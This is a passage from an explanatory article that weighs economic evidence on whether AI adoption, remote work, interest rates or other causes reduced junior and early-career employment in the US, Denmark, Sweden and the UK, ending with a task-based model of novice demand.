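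They also lined firms up by the date of their first AI advert instead of by the calendar. Junior employment at adopters showed no unusual movement in the two years before the advert, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters. We would expect this order of events if adoption caused the fall. However, the data end in March 2025, so the 8 percent figure covers only the small group of firms that first advertised by early 2023 and could be followed for eight quarters.

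The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Around 400 firms a month were becoming adopters, so more than a third of the eventual adopters had yet to place their first advert in mid-2024, when junior employment across the whole group was down 9 percent. If the firms that had yet to advertise had already cut juniors, junior employment should have fallen before the adverts appeared, and it didn't. If they hadn't, junior employment at the firms that had already advertised must have been down about 14 percent, much more than the comparison by advert date shows. Differences in method may explain part of this gap. The finding that junior employment fell at adopters still looks well supported, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

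### Why "80 percent fewer junior hires" is misleading

The change came mainly from hiring. After 2022, adopters hired four fewer juniors a quarter than they would have if they had followed the trend at other firms, and about one fewer junior left each quarter. Departures may have fallen simply because hiring did, since recent hires are the most likely to leave. Promotions, which also remove people from the junior group, rose too little to matter.

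The four missing hires are probably a reduction of about 27 percent, not the roughly 80 percent that Hosseini and Lichtinger report. They compare the four with an earlier average of 5.06 junior hires per firm each quarter, but that appears to be the average for all firms, and adopters are about five times larger than the others. An adopter hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the reduction is four out of about 15. Others have repeated the 80 percent figure, including British Progress in *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*.

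The size of the workforce provides another check. The average adopter had 546 employees, about 225 of them juniors. If four fewer juniors joined and one fewer left each quarter, the firm would lose about three juniors a quarter relative to what it would otherwise have had, and about 17 over six quarters. That is 8 percent of 225, close to the fall that Hosseini and Lichtinger measured. An actual 80 percent cut in junior hiring would have shrunk the group far more.

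### Which firms advertise for AI staff

More than half of the adopters are in information or professional services, compared with about a fifth of other firms. Almost half of the adopters' juniors work in jobs highly exposed to AI, compared with 22 percent at other firms. Adopters are also more likely to have their headquarters in California. Any shock to large, technical employers in 2023 could therefore look like an effect of AI.

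Controlling for industry helps only partly, because the categories are broad. The official "information" sector includes software companies, newspapers, film studios and telephone networks, so a software company that adopts AI may still be compared with a local newspaper that does not. If software companies cut junior staff for some other reason, the estimated effect of AI would include part of that cut.

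Staff at the comparison firms may also be using AI even if their employer never advertised an AI-related job, which Hosseini and Lichtinger call "silent" adoption. They argue that this makes their estimate too small, because some firms that use AI are counted as non-adopters. That is right if AI reduces junior employment regardless of how it is adopted. But if chatbots that employees start using on their own make juniors more worth hiring, while AI built into a firm's systems replaces juniors, the gap between the two groups combines both effects.

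Workers often use chatbots without their employer's support. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job adverts are a good guide to the use of general tools such as chatbots, so they surveyed Danish workers in exposed occupations instead. Among those whose employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided a tool or training, 41 percent had used one for work.

### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

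Humlum and Vestergaard ran two large surveys with Denmark's statistics office, in late 2023 and late 2024. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, customer support staff, journalists, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the second survey. The statistics office could link each answer to official records, so the researchers could follow pay, hours and employment month by month until December 2024. Their paper first circulated as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, and people still cite it under that title.

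Humlum and Vestergaard first compared individual workers. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9 percent more than non-users whose employers didn't. But they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed, and the gap didn't grow afterwards. A researcher with only the 2024 pay figures might have attributed the gap to chatbots. After accounting for earlier differences, Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out an average effect on pay or hours of more than 2 percent in either direction. The result was the same for daily users and for people who said they saved over an hour a day.

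The comparison between workplaces is more useful for studying novices. Humlum and Vestergaard compared the roughly 43 percent of employers that encouraged chatbot use with the rest, within the same occupation. Neither total hours worked nor the share of early-career workers changed, and the estimate for that share is precise enough to rule out a change of more than a third of a percentage point.

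Early-career workers made up about 8 percent of employment, so the largest fall in their share consistent with the Danish data, a third of a percentage point, would be about 4 percent of the group. The data do exclude a fall as large as the American estimate of 9 percent, which would have lowered the share by about 0.7 points.

Across Denmark, the early-career share fell by about 0.6 points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that 0.14 points of this would be explained if every workplace that encouraged AI use had seen the largest fall consistent with their estimates. They call this a small fraction, though it is nearly a quarter of the national decline. Their best estimate of the effect is zero, and it stays near zero where employers also bought a company chatbot and trained people to use it. Estimates for single occupations, such as software development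 and customer support, are also near zero but have wide margins of error.

Work did change in other ways. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had taken on new ones, often checking what the AI produced. Users were also more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT's release, especially IT support. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that a chatbot can give newcomers expertise they would otherwise lack, but people who have just changed occupation may instead turn to a chatbot because they are new. Either way, these people already had careers, so we couldn't infer much from their success about graduates looking for a first job.

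The main weakness of the Danish study is that the survey didn't record when employers began to encourage chatbot use. A workplace that started in October 2024 therefore counts as having encouraged it for the full two years, which would dilute any effect. A comparison between employers also misses anything that affects all of them. If Danish firms hired fewer graduates because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they had adopted it, the two groups would look the same. Humlum and Vestergaard mention this possibility themselves.

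### Why the American and Danish results differ

Labour law probably doesn't explain the difference between the Danish and American results, because Danish employers can hire and fire almost as cheaply as American ones. The dates don't explain it either. The Danish records stop three months before the American data, but the American gap was already 9 percent by mid-2024. Both studies end before coding agents came into wide use, so neither is conclusive about how AI affects junior hiring now.

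The two studies measure more similar outcomes than summaries usually suggest, since the Danish study covers early-career jobs as well as pay and hours. But they define novices differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger go by rank, so a 45-year-old in an entry-level post counts as a junior, while Humlum and Vestergaard look at people early in their careers. Both results could be right if American firms mainly cut entry-level posts held by older people. The payroll records make that unlikely, since they show that the fall was among young workers.

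The definition of "adopter" probably explains more of the difference. American adopters are the 3.7 percent of firms that advertised for someone to build AI into their work, while Danish adopters are the 43 percent of workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. Daily chatbot use was 7 percent among workers whose employers took no initiative, 18 percent where employers only encouraged use, and 28 percent where they also provided a company chatbot and training. These gaps of 11 to 21 points may be too small to change whom a firm hires.

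The Danish comparison is fairer than the American one. Whether a Danish workplace encouraged chatbots was unrelated to its size, and its measured characteristics explained hardly any of the variation in encouragement within an occupation. In the United States, adopters differ from other firms in almost every respect that Hosseini and Lichtinger report.

That leaves two explanations. Rebuilding a process around AI may reduce the need for juniors in a way that handing out chatbots doesn't, or the American adopters may have been about to cut juniors anyway. The Danish results count slightly against the first explanation, because it made no difference when employers combined encouragement, a company chatbot and training. But offering a chatbot and training is a much smaller change than hiring engineers to automate claims handling. Applying both definitions of adoption to the same firms would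 show which explanation is right.

### Young workers within the same Swedish employers

*Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly staff records from every Swedish employer. It has no data on which employers use AI, so it is an exposure study. But it compares more and less exposed occupations within the same employer, which removes the effect of company-wide hiring freezes, and it covers the whole workforce instead of one payroll company's clients.

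By the first half of 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen 5.5 percent relative to less exposed work at the same employers. For ages 26 to 30, the fall was 4.9 percent. Employment of people over 50 rose by 1.3 percent, but Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues say this result is more sensitive to how they measure exposure. Averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, the fall for the youngest group is 1 percent. Nearly all of it came in 2024 and 2025. That timing fits a technology that spreads gradually better than the sudden American drop in early 2023 does.

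The comparison has a pre-trend problem because employment in more and less exposed occupations was already diverging before ChatGPT, in every age group and by about as much as the average change afterwards. For the youngest workers, though, the earlier trend ran in the opposite direction, with employment growing faster in the more exposed occupations. Extending that trend would make the later fall look larger.

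As in the United States, firms adjusted mostly through hiring. The change in departures was about a quarter as large as the change in hires. Swedish law partly explains this, because employers generally have to dismiss the most recent hires first. A Swedish firm that needs fewer accountants for any reason will tend to stop recruiting before it dismisses anyone, and any dismissals will usually include its youngest workers. Some of the difference between age groups could therefore come from employment law rather than from what AI can do.

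Kauhanen and Rouvinen used a similar design in Finland and found no such decline. Lodefalk and colleagues reweighted their Swedish sample to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations, and used the Finnish study's preferred measure of exposure, but the Swedish decline barely changed. The results may differ because of how quickly firms in each country adopted AI or how vocational training steers young Finns into work, but nobody has established the reason.

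### Exposed firms in the United Kingdom

Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, gave each British firm an exposure score by averaging the scores of its employees' occupations. According to PoliticsHome, highly exposed firms cut total employment by 4.5 percent on average and junior positions by 5.8 percent after ChatGPT's release. Egan (2026) adds, in a Bank of England staff blog post titled *Generative AI*, that these firms became 16 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies.

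Senior employment may well have fallen too, although reports of the study usually say that the fall was almost entirely among juniors. Junior employment fell by 5.8 percent and total employment by 4.5 percent, so juniors could account for the whole fall only if they held more than three-quarters of the jobs. This calculation is approximate, because averages across firms of different sizes need not add up exactly.

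Klein Teeselink's scores show which firms could use AI. In an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, he says the whole result could reflect uncertainty, since firms may be putting off hiring because they don't know how many people they will need in a few years. He doesn't think his study shows whether AI is automating work or augmenting workers.

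British firms' own accounts are another reason for caution. Egan cites an official survey in which 23 percent of firms used AI and only 4 percent of those had reduced their workforce because of it, or about one in a hundred of all the firms surveyed. However, a manager who doesn't replace a departing junior may not count that as reducing the workforce.

| Study | Sign of AI | Who counts as a novice | Result for novices |
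|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger, US, to March 2025 | Firm advertised for staff to build AI into its work | Entry or junior rank | Employment about 9% lower after six quarters |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark, to December 2024 | Workers report that the employer encourages chatbots | Early-career workers, about 8% of employment | No detectable change |
| Lodefalk and colleagues, Sweden, to mid-2025 | Exposure of the occupation, within each employer | Aged 22 to 25 | Employment 5.5% lower |
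| Klein Teeselink, UK, 2021–25 | Average exposure of the firm's staff | Junior positions | Employment 5.8% lower at highly exposed firms |

### What job adverts can show about hiring

Researchers often use job adverts to track employers' demand because adverts are public, plentiful and quick to appear. Egan found that new online vacancies in the British occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by almost 40 percent since mid-2022, more than twice the fall in the least exposed. Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey studied hundreds of millions of adverts in 39 countries and found that postings fell by an average of 6.1 percent in occupations with many tasks that AI could automate, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026).

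The number of job adverts is an imperfect measure of hiring, though. Large employers recruit many graduates through one advert or through university visits, while a firm that wants one specialist may advertise the post several times. Vacancies per advert also vary with the kind of work. In the Swedish data of Lodefalk and colleagues, the least exposed quarter of occupations had about 2.6 vacancies per advert and the most exposed quarter had 1.4. If warehouses start to recruit 20 people with one advert instead of two, adverts for less exposed work will fall even though hiring hasn't.

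Many adverts also don't reveal who gets the job. Lodefalk and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, adverts for the most exposed occupations fell by about 6 percent more than others, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet employment of young people in those occupations was falling behind. They suggest that employers posted similar numbers of vacancies but filled fewer of them with juniors, a change that a count of adverts would miss. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that adopters posted fewer adverts from early 2023, which suggests that the firms wanted fewer people and weren't just short of applicants. Their advert data have the same limit, though, because they don't separate junior posts from senior ones.

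AI has also made job adverts easier to write. In an experiment on an online labour market, the economists Emma Wiles and John Horton offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their advert. These employers were more likely to post a job, but their posts were less likely to lead to a hire. When an advert takes a minute to write, employers who are only half-interested in hiring will post one too. Advert counts since 2023 may therefore overstate hiring, especially in office occupations where managers use AI the most.

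### Freelance markets

If AI can replace someone's work, the effect should appear on freelance platforms sooner than on payrolls. A client who wants a product description can ask a chatbot instead of hiring a freelancer. The client doesn't have to give notice and has no reason to train a beginner who might be useful in three years.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied freelancers on Upwork in the months after ChatGPT's release. Compared with freelancers in less affected fields, those in writing-related work got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. Freelancers with good records lost no less than others, and if anything those with the best past performance lost more, although Hui, Reshef and Zhou call that evidence suggestive.

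We would expect this if AI brings weak writers up to a decent standard, as it did in Noy and Zhang's experiment. Clients pay extra for a top-rated writer to avoid bad work. If a cheaper writer with ChatGPT, or ChatGPT alone, is good enough, they no longer have that reason to pay extra. In this market, AI may substitute for experts at least as much as for novices.

Teutloff and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, measured client demand rather than freelancers' earnings. They sorted job adverts on a large platform into 116 skill groups. Demand for work that ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20 to 50 percent below its earlier trend, with the largest drop in short jobs. Demand for building AI chatbots nearly tripled. But across the kinds of work that AI was supposed to complement, demand for novices declined.

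The two studies are consistent because they describe different kinds of jobs. The top-rated writers who lost income were selling something a chatbot also produces, and experience seems to have lost some of its value there. Clients stopped looking for novices in fields where someone has to make AI work, and experience seems to have kept its value in those fields.

New sellers are harder to assess than top-rated ones because a ranking based on past performance leaves out beginners who never won a first contract. Many freelancers also earn their first reviews from small, simple jobs. If clients now give those jobs to a chatbot, established sellers lose some income, but beginners may be unable to get started.

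## Ruling out remote work, interest rates and other causes

After 2020, employers let staff work from home, the Federal Reserve began its steepest run of interest-rate rises in forty years, and technology companies ended a hiring spree. Critics gave all three among their explanations for the fall in young workers' employment in the payroll data (Fortune, 2026). Any of them could have affected the same occupations that score high for AI exposure.

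Brynjolfsson and colleagues test these rival explanations by controlling for them in a single comparison. At firms with records back to 2018, they find a gap of 17.9 points in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles. If remote work caused that gap, the gap should shrink when they control for remote work, that is, when they compare occupations in which remote work is equally common. The test is only as good as the measure of the rival cause, and several of the measures here are poor.

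### Remote work

New recruits learn a lot from the people who sit near them. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) found that people at a Fortune 500 company got more feedback and mentoring when they worked next to their colleagues. Feedback dropped sharply over even a short distance, and younger workers lost the most.

The company seems to have taken this into account when hiring. It hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and resumed hiring them when the offices reopened. But for teams spread across several places, it kept choosing experienced people. A weak economy can't easily explain why one employer hired differently for two kinds of team at the same time.

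Remote work also lets firms recruit trained workers from farther away. The economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that fewer than 4 percent of workers lived more than 50 miles from their workplace in 2019. Among new hires, the figure is now over 12 percent.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested remote work against AI using 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Their novices are people hired into entry-level or junior ranks. In the adverts, they count posts that ask for no more than three years' experience. By 2025 the junior share of new hires was 8 to 11 percentage points lower than in 2019 in all four countries. (A press release, University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* (2026),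 gives this as 8 to 11 "per cent", which would be a smaller fall.)

Lambert and Schindler scored each occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its adverts in 2021 and 2022 that offered one or more remote days. They measured exposure to AI with the score by Eloundou and colleagues. Occupations rank in much the same order on both scores, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both lists, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

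The remote-work score and the AI score predict the decline in junior hiring about equally well when each is tested alone. In occupations two standard deviations higher on either score, the junior share of hires had fallen by about 5 percentage points more by 2025, and the share of adverts open to people with limited experience by about 3 points more. Two standard deviations on the remote-work score is roughly the gap between construction carpenters and financial analysts. When Lambert and Schindler put both scores into the same analysis, most of the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank by about 70 percent.

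| Units compared | Remote work alone | Remote work, with AI included | AI alone | AI, with remote work included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations within states or regions | −1.69 | −1.42 | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Broad groups of occupations within firms | −1.88 | −1.57 | −1.59 | −0.45 |

*Change in the junior share of new hires after 2022, in percentage points, for a score one standard deviation higher.*

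### Why two overlapping causes are hard to separate

Suppose there are 20 occupations. Nine score high for both AI and remote work, and nine score low for both. The other two are receptionists, who score high only for AI, and lawyers, who score high only for remote work. The correlation between the scores is then 0.8, close to the actual correlation.

Now suppose AI has no effect, and remote work lowers the junior share of hires by 5 points wherever it is common. The junior share will fall by an average of 4.5 points in the ten AI-exposed occupations and 0.5 points in the other ten. In a study that looks only at AI, it will therefore appear that AI caused a fall of 4 points.

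Including both scores gives the right answer, but only because the junior share fell among lawyers and held steady among receptionists. The other 18 occupations fit either explanation. If hotels had stopped hiring junior receptionists for an unrelated reason, and the junior share of receptionists had also fallen by 5 points, the analysis would have attributed the decline equally to AI and remote work.

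Lambert and Schindler have much more data to work with, because they use graded scores for 683 occupations. Their diagnostics imply that the overlap between the remote-work and AI scores makes their margins of error at most about 55 percent wider. When they change the measures, remote work still has a larger effect than AI in 21 of 24 combinations. The main exception among the countries is Britain, where both scores predict a fall in junior hiring in one version of the test.

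The two scores may not be equally accurate. The remote-work score is based on what employers offered, and the AI score on raters' judgments of what a model could do. An analysis that includes two overlapping scores tends to attribute the effect to the more accurate one.

Lambert and Schindler checked this with simulated data in which AI caused the whole decline and the AI score contained as much random error as real information. The analysis wrongly attributed the decline to remote work in only about 5 percent of the simulations. These simulations address random error, but the AI score also has a systematic flaw, because jobs that AI helps with and jobs that it replaces can get the same score.

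They also looked at which firms had advertised remote work in 2021 and 2022. These firms moved a further 1 to 1.3 points away from juniors, in both hires and adverts, than firms with similar exposure scores. Lambert and Schindler had no comparable record of which firms used AI, and firms that took up remote work were later more likely to invest in AI, according to research by Gregor Schubert that Deming cites. Some of the apparent effect of remote work could therefore be an effect of AI.

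### The reply from the payroll data

Controlling for remote work makes much less difference in the payroll records. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues use Lambert and Schindler's own remote-work score, the gap for young workers shrinks from 17.9 points to 15.2. With an older index of which jobs people can do from home, it shrinks to 17.3.

Young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work can't directly explain that gap, though few such jobs are in the most exposed quintile.

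Brynjolfsson and colleagues then repeated Lambert and Schindler's test as closely as they could, using the junior share of new hires in the payroll data. AI exposure still predicted a fall in that share after they accounted for remote work. They conclude that the two teams' results differ because their data differ. But the payroll test defines juniors by age and the résumé test defines them by rank, which could explain the disagreement instead. Until someone applies both definitions to the same people, neither result refutes the other.

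### How much graduate unemployment remote work explains

Emanuel and colleagues attribute 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work. They compared jobs that people can do remotely, such as software engineering, with jobs that they can't, such as mechanical engineering. In the remote-friendly jobs, young graduates' unemployment rose by almost a percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24, and older graduates' unemployment fell slightly. In the other jobs, the unemployment gap between young and older graduates widened in 2020 but soon closed.

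The 64 percent is a rough estimate of how much remote work contributed to a small rise in unemployment among graduates under 29. Their unemployment rate averaged 3.1 percent in 2017–19 and 3.7 percent in 2022–25, so remote work would account for about 0.4 of a percentage point. In its advisory announcing the study, the New York Fed (2026) cited a much larger rise among graduates aged 22 to 27, from 3.6 percent in March 2019 to 5.6 percent in March 2026, but nobody has shown that remote work explains 64 percent of that rise.

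Emanuel and colleagues report that the differences between younger and older workers persist when they hold AI exposure constant. However, their calculation stops in 2024, and unemployment figures by occupation leave out graduates who have never had a job. The paper gives good evidence that remote work hurt young graduates before AI agents spread, but little evidence about what has happened since.

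Deming thinks it is a mistake to treat AI and remote work as competing explanations. Remote work forced firms to put office routines into tickets, shared documents and message threads, which later made those routines easier to automate. If so, part of AI's effect depends on remote work having come first, and no regression can cleanly separate the effects of the two. Deming also doubts that AI was the main cause early on, since only 5.4 percent of American firms had adopted it by early 2024.

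Remote work has settled at about a quarter of American workdays, but the payroll gap was still widening in 2026, so it seems likely that something else has added to the gap. Remote work could still keep reducing junior hiring at this stable level, though, if firms adjust slowly.

### Interest rates

Higher interest rates make expansion more expensive, and a firm that puts off expanding usually stops hiring before it dismisses anyone. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that this explains the payroll findings better than AI does. They consider information, finance, and professional and technical services especially sensitive to borrowing costs. These sectors employ about 38 percent of workers in the quintile most exposed to AI and under 2 percent in the least exposed.

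Their best evidence is the timing. Job adverts in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Adverts for junior and senior posts in these occupations then fell roughly in parallel.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also point out that nearly half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, too soon in their view for AI to be the main cause. Timing is also a problem for their own explanation, interest rates, which usually take more than a month or two to affect hiring, although firms may have expected the rises.

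The parallel fall in adverts is also hard to reconcile with Lambert and Schindler's finding that exposed occupations became less open to people with limited experience. Both teams used advert data from Lightcast, but Iscenko and Curto Millet used its labels for junior and senior posts, while Lambert and Schindler used the years of experience employers asked for.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply that AI-exposed occupations are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Controlling for rate sensitivity, using a measure from a 2020 study by Zens, Böck and Zörner, changes the gap from 17.9 points to 17.8.

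Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same study to argue nearly the opposite, that interest rates hit workers in easily automated jobs hardest. The two readings are probably compatible, because the jobs that earlier technology could automate often differed from those exposed to generative AI.

The estimate barely changes with this control, but that doesn't rule out interest rates as a cause. The sensitivity measure comes from interest-rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. It also doesn't distinguish young workers from older ones. If the rate rises of 2022 hit software companies unusually hard, the control would miss that effect.

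*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different answer. It uses unemployment insurance claims up to October 2025 to calculate the risk of being on unemployment benefit in 22 broad groups of occupations. Exposed occupations seem to do much worse after ChatGPT's release when the analysis leaves out interest rates. But when it lets the effect of exposure vary with the interest rate, the separate effect of the period after ChatGPT disappears.

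This test cannot easily separate the effect of interest rates from that of anything else that followed a similar path, because there is only one national rate, which rose in 2022 and 2023 and then stayed high for a while. Unemployment claims also record people who have lost a job, so they miss most young people whom firms never hired.

The best argument against blaming interest rates is that the payroll gap kept growing while rates levelled off and then fell. Tucker estimates from census records that monetary policy explains up to a quarter of the fall in young workers' employment, and that seems reasonable.

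When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed changes that affected a whole firm, the decline among exposed young workers became significant only in 2024, so they think other causes explain at least some of the earlier fall. The 2024 date is uncertain because it comes from the November 2025 version of their within-firm estimates, and those estimates shrank in the August 2026 revision.

### Technology hiring and the general slowdown

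Technology companies recruited heavily during the pandemic, and adverts for software developers fell sharply after early 2022. Also from 2022, a tax change required American firms to deduct the cost of domestic research, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. Frank and colleagues mention this change as a possible cause of the fall but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs.

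Neither explanation accounts for most of the payroll gap. The gap hardly changes when computer occupations are left out, and it narrows only slightly without technology firms. The technology sector may still have added to the gap in some places. Employment of young people in the most exposed quintile fell by about 21 percent in the West, 13 percent in the Northeast, and 7 to 9 percent in the South and Midwest.

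Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo blames a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, according to Fortune. Iscenko and Curto Millet likewise argue that a general slowdown shrinks the youngest age group fastest. But the gap among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that don't need a degree suggests a slowdown is only part of the explanation.

### Education

Controlling for education weakens the payroll estimate more than any other control. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap falls from 17.9 points to 9.1, which is only weak evidence of any gap. At firms with records since 2021, it falls from 19.3 points to 5.9, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

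One reading is that education is a confounder, a separate cause that coincides with AI exposure. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers may think less of recent graduates than of earlier ones. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so they would then have cut back on young recruits even without ChatGPT. In that case 9.1 is the better estimate.

Education may instead be part of how AI has its effect. If AI replaces the codified knowledge that people learn for a degree, the share of graduates in an occupation partly measures how much of its work AI can take over. Controlling for that share then removes some of the effect researchers are trying to find, just as comparing only days with equally wet roads would hide some of the effect of rain on car crashes. On this reading, 17.9 is closer to the truth.

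The comparison is also weak because there is no barely exposed graduate profession to compare accountants with. Graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any occupation in the least exposed quintile.

Splitting occupations by education helps test whether a slump in graduate jobs explains the fall in employment. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, employment grew in the jobs least exposed to AI and fell in the most exposed ones, with a gap visible up to about age 30. A problem confined to graduates can't explain that gap. In occupations where more than 70 percent have degrees, employment fell with little difference by exposure, which looks more like a general problem in graduate jobs. However, Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to people of the same age without degrees, which is some evidence against a slump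 confined to graduates.

Frank and colleagues used college syllabuses to estimate how much each graduate's courses covered tasks that AI can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of these tasks found first jobs slightly faster and earned slightly more. This is evidence against the idea that AI made the skills they learned redundant.

However, the effects are small, and students choose their own courses. Frank and colleagues also found that the extra starting pay associated with more exposed occupations shrank by about 70 percent after ChatGPT's release, as we would expect if AI had reduced demand, but those salaries are estimates from a statistical model. It is safer to treat both 9 and 18 points as possible answers, because the choice between them depends on an unsettled question about education.

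### The decline that began before ChatGPT

The payroll data contain a clear pre-trend. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed, rose to about 13 points above its 2018–2019 average by mid-2020, when knowledge work was better protected from the pandemic. It was back near that average by November 2022 and about 17 points below it by June 2026.

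The total fall since mid-2020 is therefore about 30 points, of which 13 reverse the pandemic rise and 17 are below the old baseline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if exposed occupations had only been losing their pandemic gains, the fall would have stopped near the old baseline. It continued for more than three years.

That is good evidence against blaming the whole gap on the pandemic boom, but the speed of the fall doesn't fit the AI explanation well. The first 13 points took about 28 months, or 5.6 points a year. The next 17 took 43 months, or 4.7 points a year, so the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. Perhaps AI began to drive the decline as the pandemic correction ended, or perhaps a longer-lasting cause, such as remote work, was operating throughout.

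Frank and colleagues find in two other data sources that job prospects in exposed occupations began to worsen before ChatGPT's release. The risk of being on unemployment benefit in these occupations began rising in early 2022, though from an unusually low point. In 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start in the most exposed tenth of jobs, with no such shortfall in the least exposed tenth. But these graduates were also less likely to start in well-paid jobs, so the problem wasn't specific to AI exposure.

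After ChatGPT's release, the benefit figures levelled off while the payroll gap kept widening. The two measures can diverge because benefit claims mostly follow layoffs, while the payroll gap comes mainly from reduced hiring.

If the decline began before ChatGPT's release, ChatGPT can't have started it. AI may still have contributed to what followed, because models have improved continuously and firms may respond to the AI they expect as well as the AI they have. Frank and colleagues accept that their findings describe the past and don't forecast the effects of more capable models.

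### What survives the tests

| Control added | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work offered in adverts | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 (weak evidence) | −5.9 (could be chance) |
| Interest rates, remote work in adverts and graduates together | −8.0 (could be chance) | −5.1 (could be chance) |

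*Growth in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile minus growth in the least exposed, November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points.*

The estimate for young workers is negative with every control, and workers aged 35 and over show no clear shortfall with any of them. The pattern also holds with five other AI exposure scores: young people's employment fell by 10 to 13 percent in the most exposed quintile and grew in the least exposed. Including part-time and temporary workers, or firms that opened and closed, gives similar results.

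The size of the gap is much less certain. With all three controls together, the plausible range for firms with records since 2018 runs from a shortfall of 19 points to a gain of 3, so those data rule out neither the original estimate nor zero. The claim that the decline began with ChatGPT does not hold up, and most of AI's apparent effect on the junior share of hires disappears in Lambert and Schindler's data.

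The age pattern is evidence against causes that affect everyone in an occupation equally. It doesn't favour AI over remote work as an explanation, because remote work also makes novices less attractive to employers than experts. Young people's employment fell most where people use AI to automate tasks, which, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, is harder to explain by other causes. But that estimate controls only for the other measures of AI use. The jobs that people automate most may also be ones that employ many graduates or let staff work from home.

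## Working out how novices can gain productivity and lose jobs

If AI caused part of the fall in young people's employment, employers have been hiring fewer of the workers whose output AI often raises most. Hosseini and Lichtinger offer a model in which novices become more productive and firms hire fewer of them. Experiments keep workers' tasks the same, but a firm can change those tasks, so it can have less work for novices even when AI makes them faster.

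### Three effects on the demand for novices

In the model, a firm's tasks range from simplest to most complex. Seniors' advantage over juniors grows with complexity, but seniors cost more, so the firm gives juniors every task below some cut-off and seniors every task above it. Wages and the firm's total output stay fixed.

AI then takes over the simplest tasks, all of which juniors used to do, and speeds up people's work on the rest. The speed-up is at least as large for juniors as for seniors, in line with most of the experiments. The change in junior hours has three parts:

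1. Displacement: juniors lose the hours they spent on tasks that AI now does.
2. Productivity: juniors need a different number of hours for the tasks they keep.
3. Reallocation: juniors gain hours on tasks they take over from seniors.

Displacement can only reduce junior hours, and reallocation can only increase them. The number of tasks that juniors take over depends on how much more help they get from AI than seniors do, and on how quickly seniors' lead grows just above the cut-off. If AI helps both groups equally, no tasks move between them.

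The productivity effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. This elasticity is the percentage by which a firm increases its use of one task relative to another when the first becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other. An audit requires someone to check invoices and someone to judge whether the accounts are fair. Extra checking can't make up for missing judgement, so σ is close to 0. If a shop can attract customers with either leaflets or phone calls, σ between those two tasks is high.

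Suppose AI makes juniors 34 percent faster at one task and changes nothing else. The hours spent on that task, relative to hours spent on other tasks, change by a factor of 1.34^(σ−1). They fall by 25 percent if σ is 0, fall by 14 percent if it is 0.5, and stay the same if it is 1. If σ is 2, they rise by 34 percent, because the firm shifts toward the task that has become cheaper.

Automation adds to the fall. When software does some tasks cheaply, the firm uses more of those tasks and less of the ones people still do, unless it needs a fixed mix. If σ is 1 or less, juniors therefore never gain hours on the tasks they keep. Their total hours must fall if they lose more hours to automation than they take over from seniors, and may fall even if they lose fewer. If σ is above 1, their total hours could rise or fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger give the result for each range of σ but do not estimate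 which range applies to real firms.

### A worked example

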